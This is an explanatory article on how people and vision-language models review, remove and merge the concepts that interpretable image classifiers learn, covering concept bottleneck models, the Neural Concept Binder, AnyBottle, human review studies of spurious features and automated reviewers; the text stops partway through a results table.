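# Reviewing, removing and merging the concepts an image model has learned

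## What a concept vocabulary is and which parts of it can be edited

A concept vocabulary is the full list of concepts through which an image model describes a picture. A concept is a pattern that the model treats as one thing, such as a colour, a shape or a background. Most image classifiers have no such list. They turn a picture into hundreds or thousands of numbers and compute an answer from those, and people usually can't tell what a single number stands for. A model with a concept vocabulary adds a step before the answer that people can inspect and change.

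People often have reason to edit a vocabulary that a model has learned by itself. It may list the same colour twice, or contain a spurious concept, which predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. For example, "water background" is a spurious concept for seabirds when most of the training photographs show the sea. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, looks at examples of each concept and decides whether to keep it, remove it or merge it with another. How much this decision changes depends on which part of the model is edited.

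### One picture, followed through the model

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept-based classifiers, illustrates the parts with a photograph of a living room. The encoder $g$, usually a large neural network, turns the photograph $x$ into an encoding $z = g(x)$, a vector of numbers. A second function $h$ turns the encoding into one value per concept, $c = h(z)$. The photograph gets 0.8 for "indoor", 0.6 for "brightness" and, wrongly, 0.8 for "bed". The prediction layer $f$ uses only these values to compute the answer, $y = f(c)$, which here is "bedroom".

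Prediction layers are often linear, so the arithmetic is easy to follow. Suppose, with invented weights, that the score for "bedroom" is 0.5 × indoor + 1.5 × bed, and the score for "living room" is indoor + 0.5 × brightness. If the encoder gives an image values of 0.8 for indoor, 0.8 for bed and 0.6 for brightness, "bedroom" scores 1.6 and "living room" scores 1.1, so the model predicts "bedroom". If someone who can see that the room has no bed sets the bed value to 0.0, the "bedroom" score drops to 0.4 and the prediction becomes "living room", with no change to the encoder or the weights.

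A concept bottleneck model is a classifier whose answer depends on the picture only through the concept values. The name comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020). The survey counts two papers on such models from 2020 and 50 from 2025. If the vocabulary is incomplete, either the model loses information that the task needs and accuracy falls, or the values of other concepts carry that information. The second case is called leakage, and it matters to anyone who edits the list because leaked information about a concept can remain after that concept is removed.

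### Where the concepts come from

In the original concept bottleneck models, people chose and named the concepts, then marked which ones were present in each training picture. One collection of bird photographs used 112 attributes, including wing shape and eye colour. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) describes two methods that need less labelling. The first takes 50 pairs of pictures per concept, one picture with the concept and one without, fits a linear boundary between their encodings and keeps the vector $c_i$ perpendicular to that boundary. The concept's value for a new picture is the length of the projection of its encoding $z$ onto that vector, divided by the vector's length: $\langle z, c_i\rangle / \lVert c_i\rVert^2$. The second method uses a vision-language model, which places texts and images in one shared space, so the vector for the word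 "stripes" can serve as the concept. With eight dermatological concepts learned from labelled examples, the paper's model separated malignant from benign skin lesions almost as well as the unrestricted network (0.947 against 0.963 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

However, concept names can have little bearing on how a model reaches its answer. If the step from encoding to concepts and the step from concepts to answer are both linear, the two matrices multiply into one, $W_f W_c = W$, and with enough concepts, training can produce much the same classifier whatever the concepts are. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept names with random strings of letters, and separately with terms from Roman law. The models still reached over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of everyday photographs. Tidying the names in such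 a model would not improve its reasoning. To fix this, they add a non-linear layer to the step that computes the concept values.

In a prototype network, each entry in the vocabulary is an unnamed learned example, typically a patch of a training image. The model scores a new image by how closely its patches resemble these examples.

Another way to obtain concepts is to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each encoding as a few active features out of a large learned set. Each feature can then count as a concept. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from 8,192 features on top of an encoder whose weights stay frozen. Each feature gets a value for every patch of a picture, and the largest becomes the picture's value for that concept. Vocabularies of this size contain duplicates and split single concepts over several features, so the procedure selects a subset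 for each task. On average, it selects 34 features for a ten-class set of everyday objects and 447 for a difficult set of skin lesions. It cannot add a concept that the autoencoder has not learned.

A vocabulary can also consist of clusters of similar encodings, where each cluster counts as one concept. *Neural Concept Binder* (Stammer, Wüst and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that works this way. The method stores its vocabulary as an explicit table, separate from the encoder's weights, so users edit the vocabulary by changing the table.

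### How the Neural Concept Binder describes a picture

The Binder learns from unlabelled pictures. Its developers tested it on two sets of computer-generated scenes, both far simpler than photographs. CLEVR contains simple solids in three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials. In CLEVR-Easy, size and material never vary.

The encoder comes from *Neural Systematic Binder* (Singh, Kim and Ahn, 2022) and divides a picture twice. It first divides the picture into slots, one for each object. The encoder computes features for each location in the picture and uses attention weights to share that location among the slots. The weights for each location sum to one, so one slot's share can grow only if other slots' shares shrink. After several rounds, each slot typically covers one object.

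The encoder then divides each slot into blocks, which are meant to hold one property each. A small recurrent network updates each block separately. At the end of every round the encoder replaces the block $s$ with a weighted mixture of a limited set of learned vectors $C$ that belong to that block position alone:

$$s \leftarrow \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s\,C^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) C$$

Here $d$ is the length of the block. This restriction pushes each block towards a single property. When Singh and colleagues removed it, the slots still separated the objects, but the blocks separated the properties much less cleanly.

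The encoder learns which block to use for a property such as colour, so Singh and colleagues identified each block's property after training. They grouped the values in each block and looked at the objects in each group. In a model for CLEVR-Easy, one block's values separated the objects by colour, another's by shape and another's by position.

Training the Binder takes two steps. In the first, a decoder $g'$ reconstructs each picture from its blocks. The basic loss is the mean squared error between the picture and its reconstruction, $L = \mathrm{MSE}(x, g'(g(x)))$. This takes about 108 GPU hours. The encoder uses 8 blocks per object for CLEVR-Easy and 16 for CLEVR.

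The second step builds the vocabulary. The developers ran the finished encoder on pictures that each showed one object and kept the slot with the highest attention value. This shortcut agreed with the true object outlines in 99.45% of 2,000 pictures. They then clustered each block's encodings separately with the HDBSCAN algorithm. From each cluster they stored the average encoding, called the prototype, and several actual encodings. All of these can be called exemplars because each represents the concept in the same way. Each block then has a list of pairs $(\mathrm{enc}_l, v_l)$, where $\mathrm{enc}_l$ is a stored encoding and $v_l$ is its cluster's symbol, a number. This step takes a few hours on an ordinary processor.

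To describe a new object, the Binder takes each block encoding $z$, finds the closest exemplar in that block's list and returns its symbol:

$$c = v_{l^*}, \qquad l^* = \arg\min_l\, d(\mathrm{enc}_l, z)$$

The distance $d$ is Euclidean. Stammer, Wüst and colleagues also tried a majority vote among several close exemplars, but it did no better.

An object that took 2,048 numbers to describe now takes at most 16 symbols, with little information lost. A decision tree trained on 2,000 examples recovered the properties of CLEVR-Easy objects with 99.0% accuracy from the symbols and 99.8% from the full encodings. With only 20 examples, accuracy was 94.2% from the symbols and 64.9% from the full encodings. On these scenes, the table holds nearly everything a later step needs, so a bad edit can destroy a lot of useful information.

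### Why there are two purples

In the colour block of one Binder for CLEVR-Easy, two concepts both contained purple objects, and a third contained a mixture of colours. Both faults result from how the clustering works.

HDBSCAN looks for dense regions with sparser ones between them. According to the documentation of hdbscan, the software library that the Binder uses, the algorithm starts with all points joined in one network and removes the longest links first, so that the data falls apart into smaller and denser groups. Sometimes a break leaves a fragment below a minimum size. The algorithm then treats the fragment as stray points, and the larger group keeps its identity. When both pieces reach the minimum, the break counts as a true split. Whether the final clustering keeps the original group or its two parts depends on their stability,

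$$\sum_{p}\left(\lambda_p - \lambda_{\text{birth}}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\text{distance}}$$

where $\lambda_{\text{birth}}$ marks the point at which the cluster first appears and $\lambda_p$ the point at which member $p$ drops out of it. If the two parts together score higher than the whole, the parts stay.

The algorithm uses no colour names, and nobody fixes the number of clusters beforehand. If purple objects under slightly different light form two dense patches with a sparse region between them, two purple clusters can be correct by the algorithm's standard. The Binder's developers tried minimum cluster sizes from 5 to 100 and picked the one with the best score for density and separation, which also doesn't account for what people mean by "purple". They later suspected that the score was a poor guide, after the library's default settings did slightly better in some of their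 tests on CLEVR, although the difference was well within the variation between runs.

Duplicates also arise across blocks. CLEVR objects vary in five properties (shape, colour, size, material and position), but the encoder has 16 blocks. When Stammer, Wüst and colleagues examined how one classifier recognised large grey cubes, they found grey in four blocks, mixed with red in one of them. Removing grey from one of these blocks leaves it in the other three.

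Uninformative clusters also arise when a block holds nothing relevant, because the clustering still divides it into groups. Other blocks hold position, which varies continuously, so the boundaries between clusters are arbitrary. Most blocks ended up with no more than 20 concepts on CLEVR-Easy and 50 on CLEVR, but the few blocks with irrelevant or positional content had far more.

### A colour block small enough to check by hand

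The effect of an edit is easy to compute in a toy version of the colour block, where each encoding is two numbers and the block stores four exemplars, one per concept. The table holds only symbols, and the names are included for human readers.

| Concept | Stored exemplar | Distance from a new object at (0.8, 3.9) |
|---|---|---|
| grey | (0, 0) | 3.98 |
| red | (4, 0) | 5.04 |
| purple-1 | (0, 4) | 0.81 |
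| purple-2 | (1, 4) | 0.22 |

The closest exemplar is purple-2, so the new object gets the symbol purple-2. An object at (0.4, 3.9) would get purple-1, since the border between the two purples is at 0.5 on the first axis. A person would call both objects purple, but a prediction layer receives different symbols for them and has to learn separately what each one implies.

The nearest-exemplar rule also assigns a symbol to every object, even one that fits no concept in the vocabulary, although HDBSCAN itself can leave a stray point outside every cluster. Suppose an object is green, a colour missing from this vocabulary, and lands at (2, 2). It is 2.83 from grey, red and purple-1 but 2.24 from purple-2, so it too becomes purple-2.

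### Correcting a value, editing the vocabulary, fine-tuning the encoder

"Correcting a concept" can mean changes that differ widely in reach. The smallest is to overwrite one concept value for one picture, as with the bed in the living room. In the toy block, someone could replace purple-2 with purple-1 for the object at (0.8, 3.9). This would not change the table, so the next object at that position would get purple-2 again. Such corrections help with the case at hand, but how much they help is hard to predict from a model's accuracy. In one comparison by Koh and colleagues, corrections were less effective with a linear prediction layer than with a non-linear one, although the two kinds of model were about equally accurate before any corrections.

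An edit to the vocabulary changes the description of every picture it affects, including future ones. In the Binder, a person can edit the stored pairs by giving one concept's exemplars the symbol of another, deleting pairs or adding new ones. If the exemplar at (1, 4) takes the symbol of purple-1, every object in that region is described as the same purple from then on. The encoder and all the distances stay the same, but a prediction layer that learned to use purple-2 will no longer receive that symbol and may need retraining.

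Yuksekgonul and colleagues drew the same contrast between fixing the answer for one input and editing the model for all inputs. In their models, a person can make the general edit by changing a concept's weight in the prediction layer. This changes how the model uses its vocabulary but leaves the concept vectors, and therefore the vocabulary itself, unchanged. It is easy to confuse this with editing the vocabulary, since both can stop a concept from influencing the answer.

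Fine-tuning the encoder means training it further, which changes its weights and therefore the position of every encoding. It becomes necessary when the encoder fails to separate things that the task needs to distinguish. If dark blue and purple objects had identical encodings, no new symbol, deletion or extra exemplar could distinguish them, because the nearest-exemplar rule uses only the encoding. Fine-tuning also makes the table out of date, since its exemplars come from the old weights. Someone has to recompute them and possibly repeat the clustering, after which an earlier verdict on purple-2 may no longer correspond to any concept. Stammer, Wüst and colleagues describe fine-tuning as the way to repair a poor encoder, but their own revision experiments changed only the table.

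Some limits come from choices made before any training, so further training of the same encoder does not remove them. *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning* (2026) describes a more recent model that also relies on slots and also needs its maximum number of objects set by hand. It compresses its encodings so strongly that fine detail disappears from highly textured pictures. A reviewer who wanted to add a concept for a particular weave or grain would have no encodings to use as exemplars.

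## Showing concepts to people and collecting their verdicts

The Binder's table stores each concept as a number with a few encodings, which nobody can judge by reading. Someone has to turn the entries for purple-1 and purple-2 back into pictures before a reviewer can decide whether to merge them. There are several ways to do this, and a fault that is obvious in one view can be invisible in another.

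### What each view of a concept reveals

*Neural Concept Binder* describes four ways to inspect a vocabulary. One of them, implicit inspection, shows examples of a single concept, either its stored exemplars or other pictures that receive the same symbol. A reviewer needs to see both. For example, the green object labelled purple-2 in the toy colour block isn't a stored exemplar, so a reviewer would find the mistake only by looking at a wider sample of purple-2 objects.

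A reviewer who sees examples of only one concept can't tell whether another concept duplicates it. Comparative inspection shows examples of two concepts side by side so that the reviewer can look for a difference. But a block with 50 concepts has 1,225 pairs, too many to compare by eye. Similarity inspection narrows the choice by finding concepts whose encodings are close together. In the toy block, the two purple concepts are 1.0 apart and every other pair is at least 4.0 apart, so a reviewer would start with the purples. Similarity inspection can also reveal a fault in the encoder, when two concepts have close encodings but look quite different to a person.

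In interventional inspection, the reviewer replaces one object's block with an exemplar of another concept and looks at what changes when the Binder's decoder rebuilds the picture. If every example of a concept is a purple cube, the examples fit "purple" and "cube" equally well. But if swapping the concept into a grey sphere produces a purple sphere, the concept is "purple". How well people use these four views is an open question, because the Binder's experiment on revising concepts used a simulated human.

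Most classifiers have no decoder that draws pictures, and a sparse autoencoder's decoder only rebuilds encodings, so reviewers usually see the pictures or patches that activate a concept most strongly. These often have several things in common. To show which one the concept is, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, added a heatmap of where the concept is active and a copy of the picture altered to make the concept more active. In one set of pictures, the concept could have been ground, water or sky, and the heatmap highlighted the ground. When a heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, the altered copy showed that the concept was the wires. Singla and Feizi warn that these aids may miss properties that occupy no particular region, such as a person's gender or race.

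The strongest examples may also be unrepresentative. To check this, Singla and Feizi ranked the pictures of a class by how active the concept was and kept the top 65, about 5% of the class. They showed crowd workers the first five and the last five of these, with heatmaps. For 152 of 160 concepts, most workers thought both groups of heatmaps focused on the same thing. This supports judging the top 5% from five pictures, but they did not test the other 95%, where a concept may be weakly active for other reasons.

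Text names are the quickest way to review concepts, but they are also easy to get wrong. In the AnyBottle experiments, Stammer, Rao and colleagues had an automated agent name the concepts. It called one of them "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the pictures more plausibly show the handle of a chainsaw. A reviewer who saw only the name might well remove a useful concept from a chainsaw detector. People can test a name by applying it to pictures without seeing the concept's activations. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowd workers selected all the images that contained, for example, a "ground beetle", and their answers gave an estimate of how well the name matched the activity of a single unit in the network. Each task took about 15 seconds and paid five cents. Reviewers also seem to agree more when they judge pictures. In a study of CBDebug, a method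 for retraining models after a removal, they agreed far more on image patches than on text concepts.

### Shortening the list first

If the prediction layer is linear, the simplest way to avoid inspecting all 8,192 concepts is to sort them by their weight for a class and review those with the largest weights. However, a concept with a large weight matters little if it is rarely active. Singla and Feizi therefore multiplied each weight by the concept's average activation in pictures that the model assigned to the class. They reviewed the top five concepts per class and found more spurious ones in fourth and fifth place than higher up, so they would probably have found more in a longer list.

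AnyBottle chooses its subset with the help of a teacher, an unrestricted classifier trained on the same encoder. It looks for the few concepts that best reproduce the teacher's outputs. The first concept is the one that best explains how these outputs vary across the training pictures. For tasks with many classes, the procedure can start with one concept per class instead. After that, each round adds one concept:

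1. Fit the teacher's outputs from the concepts selected so far, using least squares with a constant term. The part that remains unexplained is the residual $R$.
2. Take the pictures with the largest residuals. In each, find the patches that matter for the teacher's answer but not for the answer of the current prediction layer.
3. List the unselected concepts that are most active in those patches. Drop any that appear in too few pictures, rank the rest by $\delta_j \log(1+n_j)$, where $\delta_j$ is a concept's mean strength and $n_j$ the number of pictures it appears in, and keep the top of the ranking.
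4. Score each remaining candidate against the residual and add the best one.
5. Retrain the prediction layer on the enlarged set and measure its accuracy on validation pictures.

The score in step 4 is

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^{\top} R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert}$$

where $c_j$ holds the concept's value for every picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four pictures and one output, and that the residuals are 0.6, 0.4, −0.5 and −0.5. A concept with value 1 for the first two pictures and 0 for the others scores 1.0/√2 ≈ 0.71. A concept that is also active in the third picture scores 0.5/√3 ≈ 0.29, and one that is active in all four scores zero. The procedure thus favours concepts that are active where the current set falls short and quiet elsewhere.

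The loop ends when no good candidate remains, accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, progress stalls or it reaches a limit on rounds. It then returns the set of concepts that did best on the validation pictures. On a dataset with ten classes of everyday objects, round 11 added a toothed chain, which helped with chainsaws, and round 15 added small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

The table gives results for six image tasks. Accuracy is balanced, meaning every class counts equally, and is shown as the difference from the teacher's in percentage points. All figures are averages over three runs.

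| Task | Classes | Concepts selected | Accuracy compared with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Imagenette) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Vehicles and machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

The same method also works on text. Stammer, Rao and colleagues report 90.4% accuracy with 94 concepts for news topics and 76.0% with 100 concepts for sentences from medical abstracts. When they replaced the selection steps with random choice, the average image vocabulary grew from 145 to 231 concepts and the average gap to the teacher widened from 0.4 to 2.1 points.

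The order of selection also helps reviewers, because the final prediction layer trains on randomly shortened versions of the list and so can answer from the first few concepts alone. The model recognised one gorilla with over 90% confidence from two concepts, but it took 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear. A reviewer investigating one wrong answer may therefore need to read only a few concepts.

A short list can still contain spurious concepts, because the procedure selects whatever reproduces the teacher's behaviour. If the teacher uses the water to identify seabirds, "water background" will probably be on the list. Having it listed makes the problem easier to find, but a person still has to recognise that the concept is spurious. Stammer, Rao and colleagues recommend that people make such a check but did not test one.

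### Thirty volunteers remove concepts by name

In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether people's verdicts improve a model. They set up nine scenarios, each with a five-class model and a deliberate flaw in the training pictures of one class. In one scenario every keyboard appeared with a cat, and in another every car appeared with snow. The test pictures of the affected class lacked the extra object or setting.

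The 30 volunteers were machine-learning practitioners and researchers. For each scenario, they saw the five classes and the names of the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. They were instructed to remove concepts that might harm accuracy in the real world and told that completely unrelated concepts could be good candidates. Removing a concept set its weight to zero, with no retraining. The volunteers learned how accurate the models were only after finishing all nine scenarios.

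On average, they removed 3.65 concepts in 34.3 seconds per scenario. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the result with two other ways of removing the same number of concepts from the same ten. One chose concepts at random, and the other was a greedy search that repeatedly dropped the concept whose removal most improved test accuracy. They call the greedy search an oracle because it relies on test results that a reviewer would not have.

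| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 0.620 |
| Random removal | 0.604 |
| Removal by volunteers | 0.719 |
| Greedy removal (oracle) | 0.740 |

Removing concepts at random made the models slightly worse, so the gain came from the volunteers' choices. Every volunteer improved the models on average, although only eight of the 30 did so in all nine scenarios. In three scenarios the volunteers did better on average than the greedy search, for example 0.777 against 0.737 for the cars in snow. The greedy search is not an upper limit because it considers one removal at a time.

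The benefit varied widely between scenarios. Accuracy on keyboards rose from 0.520 to 0.787, but accuracy on televisions, which had all appeared with fireplaces in training, rose only from 0.420 to 0.459. The greedy search reached just 0.483 on televisions, so even an ideal reviewer could have gained little from those ten names. Overall accuracy also rose less because the affected class is only one of five. In a variant of the model with an extra connection from the encoder to the answer, accuracy on keyboards rose by 27 points, but accuracy across all five classes rose only from 0.764 to 0.811.

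These were favourable conditions. The volunteers understood what a concept weight was, and the name "cat" alone is enough to show that the concept is irrelevant to a keyboard. A dermatologist's list of pigment patterns would be harder to review. The study does show that people can make useful removals in about half a minute when the list is short and the spurious concept has a clear name.

### Two people review a thousand ImageNet classes

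Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did a larger review, *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They searched all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, for what they call harmful spurious features, which make a classifier predict a class even when the object itself is absent. Their best-known example is the bird feeder, which appears whole or in part in about 30% of the training pictures of hummingbirds.

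For each class $k$, they split the classifier's score for a picture $x$ into components plus a constant:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{const}$$

Each component serves as a concept and captures one way in which the training pictures of the class differ, such as whether they contain a feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components that varied most, out of the classifier's 2,048 per class, and generated a picture for each by starting from plain grey and making small changes that increased the component. They kept the ten components whose generated pictures the classifier assigned to the class with the most confidence.

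A machine-learning researcher then looked at these ten. For each, the screen displayed the generated picture and the five training photographs with the highest values, all with heatmaps. The researcher marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

- the generated picture mainly showed something that doesn't belong to the class
- the same thing appeared in all five photographs
- the heatmaps lay mostly outside the class object

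This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 marked components. A second person checked all 337 and removed those they disagreed with, which left 322 components in 233 classes.

The second check catches only false alarms. The second person reviewed only the components that the first had marked as spurious, so nobody knows how many spurious components both missed. The second person rejected only 15 of the 337 but knew that a colleague had already marked every one, so the low number is weak evidence that two people working independently would agree. A team could estimate its misses by mixing some unmarked concepts into the second reviewer's list without saying which they are.

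Singla and Feizi had instead asked five crowd workers to judge each concept, and the majority decided. The workers saw a description of the class and said whether the concept was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They also gave a reason and rated their confidence. They judged 160 of 1,160 concepts to be spurious, in 93 of 232 classes. When researchers later extended this approach to all of ImageNet, they found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, nearly twice as many as Neuhaus and colleagues found.

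Much of the difference probably comes from the question each review asked. The crowd workers mainly judged where the concept was, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues also required signs that it could trigger the class by itself. The two reviews also used different classifiers and lists of candidates, so we can't use the counts to judge which was more careful. Despite its larger count, the earlier approach missed the bird feeder that Neuhaus and colleagues found, because the top five neurons for hummingbirds all responded to similar pictures.

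Neuhaus and colleagues also checked their verdicts against the behaviour of models, using real photographs that contained a spurious feature but not the class object. Four classifiers labelled pictures of feeders as hummingbirds, in two cases even though the feeder had bees on it and "bee" was an available class. This test supports the verdicts more strongly than agreement between reviewers does, because reviewers can share the same wrong idea of what a model responds to.

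This review covered ten components in 45 seconds, or 4.5 seconds each. At that speed, reviewing AnyBottle's 34 concepts for everyday objects would take under three minutes, its 447 for skin lesions about 34 minutes, and the full 8,192 over ten hours. These are low estimates for most reviews, since the researcher was looking for one kind of fault and didn't have to name anything or compare pairs.

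### What people judge well and badly

People are good at noticing an object that does not belong in a class, and often good at naming a concept, but they are worse at saying exactly where the concept applies. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports a small user study in which 16 people looked at two features of a sparse autoencoder trained on image patches. Most correctly named them as branches and water. They then had to predict how active each feature would be in the patches of new pictures. The correlation between prediction and truth averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 would be perfect, and varied a good deal between people. Six of the 20 test pictures did not activate the feature at all. Only seven people recognised all or nearly all of these, and those seven had written more detailed descriptions beforehand.

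The result matters for removal because a reviewer who calls a concept "water" may assume that it covers all water and nothing else. Asking reviewers to predict a few new pictures before giving a verdict would show when this assumption is wrong, but would slow the review.

How well people understand a concept also depends on the encoder. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, with 377 participants and sparse-autoencoder features from six encoders. Participants saw a generated picture and nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, with their heatmaps. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture. A click on a spot of average activation scored 50, and one on the strongest spot scored 100. Other participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to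 5.

Features from a conventional encoder trained on labelled pictures scored 86. Features from DINOv2, a popular encoder of about the same size that learns without labels, scored 71. The spread of the encoders' features predicted these scores, but their accuracy on standard tasks did not. People understood features better when the activity was concentrated in a small region, such as an object part, than when it covered much of the scene. The correlation was 0.91, though across only six encoders. Colin and colleagues had already left out features active in more than 10% of patches, so a reviewer of an unfiltered vocabulary should expect some harder cases.

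Of the six encoders, participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5. Yet DINOv2 came last both on the clicking task and on agreement between participants' descriptions. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a weak reason to accept a removal. Agreement between independent descriptions is more informative, and a team can measure it by having two people describe each concept before they discuss it.

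The format of the question can also inflate reviewers' scores. Many earlier studies showed people pictures that strongly activated a feature and pictures that barely did, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it. Colin and colleagues repeated this test but replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the feature. Participants should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, apparently because they could rule out the wrong picture without understanding the feature. An earlier study had rated the first model as easier to interpret, 83% against 80%, but the second model does better when each score is compared with that model's result in the repeated test. Asking reviewers to click on a region or write a description avoids this problem,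 because there is no second picture to rule out.

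## Using vision-language models as reviewers

When a vocabulary has too many concepts for people to review, vision-language models can do some of the work for a few cents per concept. The cheapest methods compare a concept's pictures with a list of words, and the most expensive let a model run experiments on each concept. A keyword search, a threshold or a person then usually turns the model's answer into an edit. If the rule used at this step is poor, the edit can be wrong even when the model's answer is good.

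### Matching pictures to a word list

The method that needs the least computation doesn't require the vision-language model to write an answer. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use the shared picture-and-text space of a vision-language model such as CLIP to review the components of another model, which can be single units or sparse-autoencoder features. For each component, they collect the pictures that activate it most strongly and crop them to the relevant region. CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors, $\vartheta$, represents the component. For models trained on ImageNet, 30 pictures gave a stable average.

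A reviewer can then search for components by typing a word. The search ranks each component by

$$s(\vartheta_{\text{word}}, \vartheta) - s(\vartheta_{\text{empty}}, \vartheta)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and $\vartheta_{\text{empty}}$ is the vector for a text template with no word filled in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one component has a similarity of 0.28 to "water" and 0.20 to the empty template, and another has 0.30 and 0.27. The first scores 0.08 and the second only 0.03, because the second resembles almost any text. To label a component, the method picks the most similar word from a fixed list, or no word if the similarity is too low.

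SemanticLens also automates part of an audit. Someone supplies a list of valid concepts and a list of spurious ones, and the method compares every component with both. For a seabird classifier, the valid list might include "webbed feet" and the spurious list "water" and "boat". Components that match neither list count as unexpected, which is useful because many older audits test only for concepts that someone has thought of. The method also estimates how much each component contributed to a prediction, so a reviewer can start with the spurious components that contributed most and trace them to training pictures.

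The output is a sorted list for a person to act on, and the list depends on the words supplied. If a component responds to two unrelated things, its average vector may not be close to either. Matching also can't separate properties that always occur together in the pictures that activate the component most strongly, such as a colour and a shape. Stammer and colleagues similarly criticise naming concepts in a single pass with CLIP, which they say takes little compute but tends to miss where a concept stops applying.

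### Writing one description and acting on it

A model can instead write its own description, which frees the reviewer from a fixed list. An early example is MILAN, a method from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022). For each unit in a network, MILAN takes the 15 pictures that activate it most and marks the active regions. A captioning model trained on human descriptions of such regions proposes candidate descriptions $d$ for this set of regions $E$. MILAN chooses the one with the highest value of

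$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

The second term favours specific descriptions over ones that would suit any unit. For example, suppose "an object" has a probability of 0.05 both for these regions and in general, while "splashes of water" has a probability of 0.04 for these regions but only 0.0001 in general. "Splashes of water" scores −1.38, higher than the −2.40 for "an object", although it is slightly less likely for these regions.

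Hernandez and colleagues used the descriptions to edit a classifier. They trained it on photographs from ten classes, with the correct class name printed in the corner of half of them. They then tested it on pictures labelled in the same way with a random class name, which was usually wrong. The classifier was 58.8% accurate on these adversarial pictures and 69.9% accurate on ordinary ones.

They then searched the descriptions of 1,024 units for "text", "word" or "letter" and found 300 matches. They ranked these units by how much accuracy on ordinary validation pictures fell when each was removed alone, then deleted them one by one, least important first. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the adversarial pictures had risen by 4.9 points. Ranking all the units this way, without using the descriptions, gained less than one point, so the descriptions helped find the right units. However, they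 also used the adversarial pictures to decide when to stop. When they chose the stopping point without those pictures, the gain was 3.1 points. Even a gain of 4.9 points closes less than half of the 11-point gap.

A keyword search fails when a description uses other words, such as "signs", but a language model can judge the meaning. *SpurLens* (2025), a method for finding spurious cues, asks GPT-4 three yes-or-no questions about each candidate: can it exist without the class, is it part of the class, and do all or almost all examples of it have the class? A bird feeder passes as a spurious cue for hummingbirds because the answers are yes, no and no. These questions are a good template for a verdict, but they are about the world, so they can't show whether the classifier uses bird feeders.

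*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits the last four layers of a CLIP encoder into 4,096 components and describes each with a set of five concepts. GPT-5-mini rates from 1 to 5 how strongly each set relates to "background" or "location", and the method sets every component rated 3 or higher to zero. The rating model receives no images, so it cannot detect a wrong description. Because 3 is the middle of the scale, the method also removes doubtful cases, some of which may be useful.

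### Testing the description on new pictures

The next step up in cost is to check whether a description predicts the concept's behaviour on pictures that played no part in writing it. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, did this for sparse-autoencoder features inside models that answer questions about pictures. GPT-4o-mini received the examples that activated a feature most strongly and wrote a short description. A classification task on held-out examples then gave the description an F1 score, which combines two shares: how many of the examples it picks are truly active (precision, $P$), and how many of the active examples it picks (recall, $R$):

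$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

One feature received a description about the direction in which objects face, with an F1 of 0.8. A description would get that score if, given ten held-out pictures that activate the feature and ten that don't, it matched eight of the first group and two of the second. But the description "a picture", which matches all 20, would still score 0.67. A team that sets a minimum score should therefore first calculate the score of a useless description.

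Batra and colleagues lightly reviewed the descriptions by hand and used them only as a qualitative check. They chose which features to remove by measuring when each feature was active. This separation is sensible because a high F1 shows that a description fits the feature but not that the feature is spurious.

### An agent that runs its own experiments

Held-out pictures may still share the dataset's accidental patterns, such as every purple object being a cube. An agent can make the missing pictures, for example of a purple sphere. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, in which the vision-language model GPT-4V writes short programs that use a set of tools. MAIA can retrieve the pictures that activate a unit most, generate new pictures from text, edit existing ones and measure how the unit responds. To limit confirmation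 bias, it can also have a fresh copy of GPT-4V, with no record of the earlier experiments, describe the highlighted regions. It keeps running experiments until it settles on an answer.

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested whether MAIA could remove spurious features from a classifier of four dog breeds. In the computer-generated training pictures, each breed usually appeared with one type of background, and the test pictures changed these pairings. The team chose 50 of the 512 units in the final layer with a sparse regression, which pushes most weights to zero. For each unit, MAIA saw only the pictures that activated it most strongly, taken from a validation set with the same bias as the training data. MAIA ran experiments on all 50 units and judged that 22 responded to a single breed regardless of background. The team then trained a new prediction layer on those 22 units, still using the biased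 pictures.

| Units used | How the team chose them | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | Original model | 0.731 |
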